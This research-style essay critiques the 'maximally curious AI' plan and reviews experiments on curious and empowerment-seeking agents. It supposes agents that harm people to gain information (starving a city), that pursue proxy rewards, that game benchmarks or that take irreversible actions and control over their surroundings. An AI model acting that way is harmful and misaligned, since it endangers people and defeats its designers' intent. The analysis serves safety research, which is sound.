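Elon Musk's plan for a maximally curious AI assumes the opposite, that curiosity would make an AI safe. When he proposed it, he also said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could. Scott Alexander criticised the plan on Astral Codex Ten but appreciated Musk's concern about the problem.

Musk's argument is strongest for an agent that seeks learnable information rather than raw surprise. Human society is open-ended in much the sense that Hughes and colleagues define, because people keep producing science, art and institutions that nobody could have predicted but that others can learn to understand. Such an agent might therefore never run out of reasons to study humanity.

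But an agent may learn more from people by experimenting on them than by watching them. Suppose an agent learns 5 bits a day from watching a city and would learn 8 if it cut off the city's food supply. An agent that maximised information would cut off the food, unless it also valued people's welfare.

*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also distinguishes two kinds of curiosity. An agent might want the truth because accurate predictions help it achieve its goals, or it might love a subject for its own sake, as a child loves dinosaurs. In the first case, how the agent treats people depends on its other goals, which the plan doesn't specify. In the second, the agent still has a reason to starve the city.

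Another problem is the gap that Ecoffet and colleagues describe between what a search rewards and what an agent pursues. An agent trained on a curiosity reward could come to value something else that was merely common in its training, such as sudden changes on a screen. Musk's plan therefore works only if curiosity is a safe goal and training reliably produces it. The experiments on curious agents give little reason for confidence in either.

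### Conditions for carrying the results over

The experiments on curiosity and empowerment would be a good guide to deployed open-ended agents only if several conditions held. One is that the intrinsic reward has enough weight to influence what the agent does. The intrinsic reward was the only reward in some of the clearest laboratory cases, such as the agent that drove in and out of a maze in Bank Heist. Agents that also had another goal were sometimes much less affected. One lingered in front of a noisy television, but its success rate fell only a little.

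Novelty bonuses for language models often have a cap or fade during training, and current models generally have low curiosity scores. Developers are more likely to give novelty a large weight in an agent that they leave to explore for long periods without a task. But the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that developers can pursue open-endedness with an archive and benchmark scores instead of a curiosity reward. Such an agent would be more likely to game the benchmark than to be drawn to static.

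The harm would also depend on whether the agent can take irreversible actions. Games and simulators usually reset after each episode, so an agent that destroys something irreplaceable in 1% of episodes looks fairly safe. Without resets, and assuming the same risk each time, the object has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 episodes. But a world without resets may also prevent some bad habits, because the agent can't practice an action it can take only once, such as breaking a particular vase.

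Ecoffet and colleagues propose a test in which an agent must discover as many new behaviours as possible without once trying one that crashes into a wall. Hughes and colleagues suggest adapting safe-exploration methods and side-effect penalties to open-ended systems. Both approaches are easier to apply when designers can list the dangers in advance, which they may not be able to do for an agent that keeps inventing new behaviours.

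Whether other people lose control depends on how much they share with the agent. Most of the curious agents were alone in their environments, while Disempower-Grid was unusually crowded. An agent that proves theorems on an isolated computer is more like those solitary agents, while one that manages a company's files or a building's heating has more opportunities to interfere with other people. Interactions between agents could create further problems. Hughes and colleagues warn that two systems that are each open-ended on their own might stop each other from producing anything new.

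Problems seen in small agents could become either milder or worse in more capable ones. A better world model can learn patterns that a weaker one would treat as noise, so a more capable agent should waste less time on things like the digits of π. But it would also be better at finding destructive experiments and at gaining control over its surroundings. In Disempower-Grid, giving assistants more power sometimes reduced the harm to bystanders and sometimes increased it, depending on the assistant's objective.

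Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from the move between simulation and the real world, because open-ended search usually takes too many resources to run outside a simulator. They suggest studying this move with fewer resources by training agents in a crude simulator and then testing them in a more accurate one. Researchers could adapt this to study disorder by putting fragile objects and people only in the second simulator. They could then measure whether agents are any more careful there after learning to explore where nothing could break.
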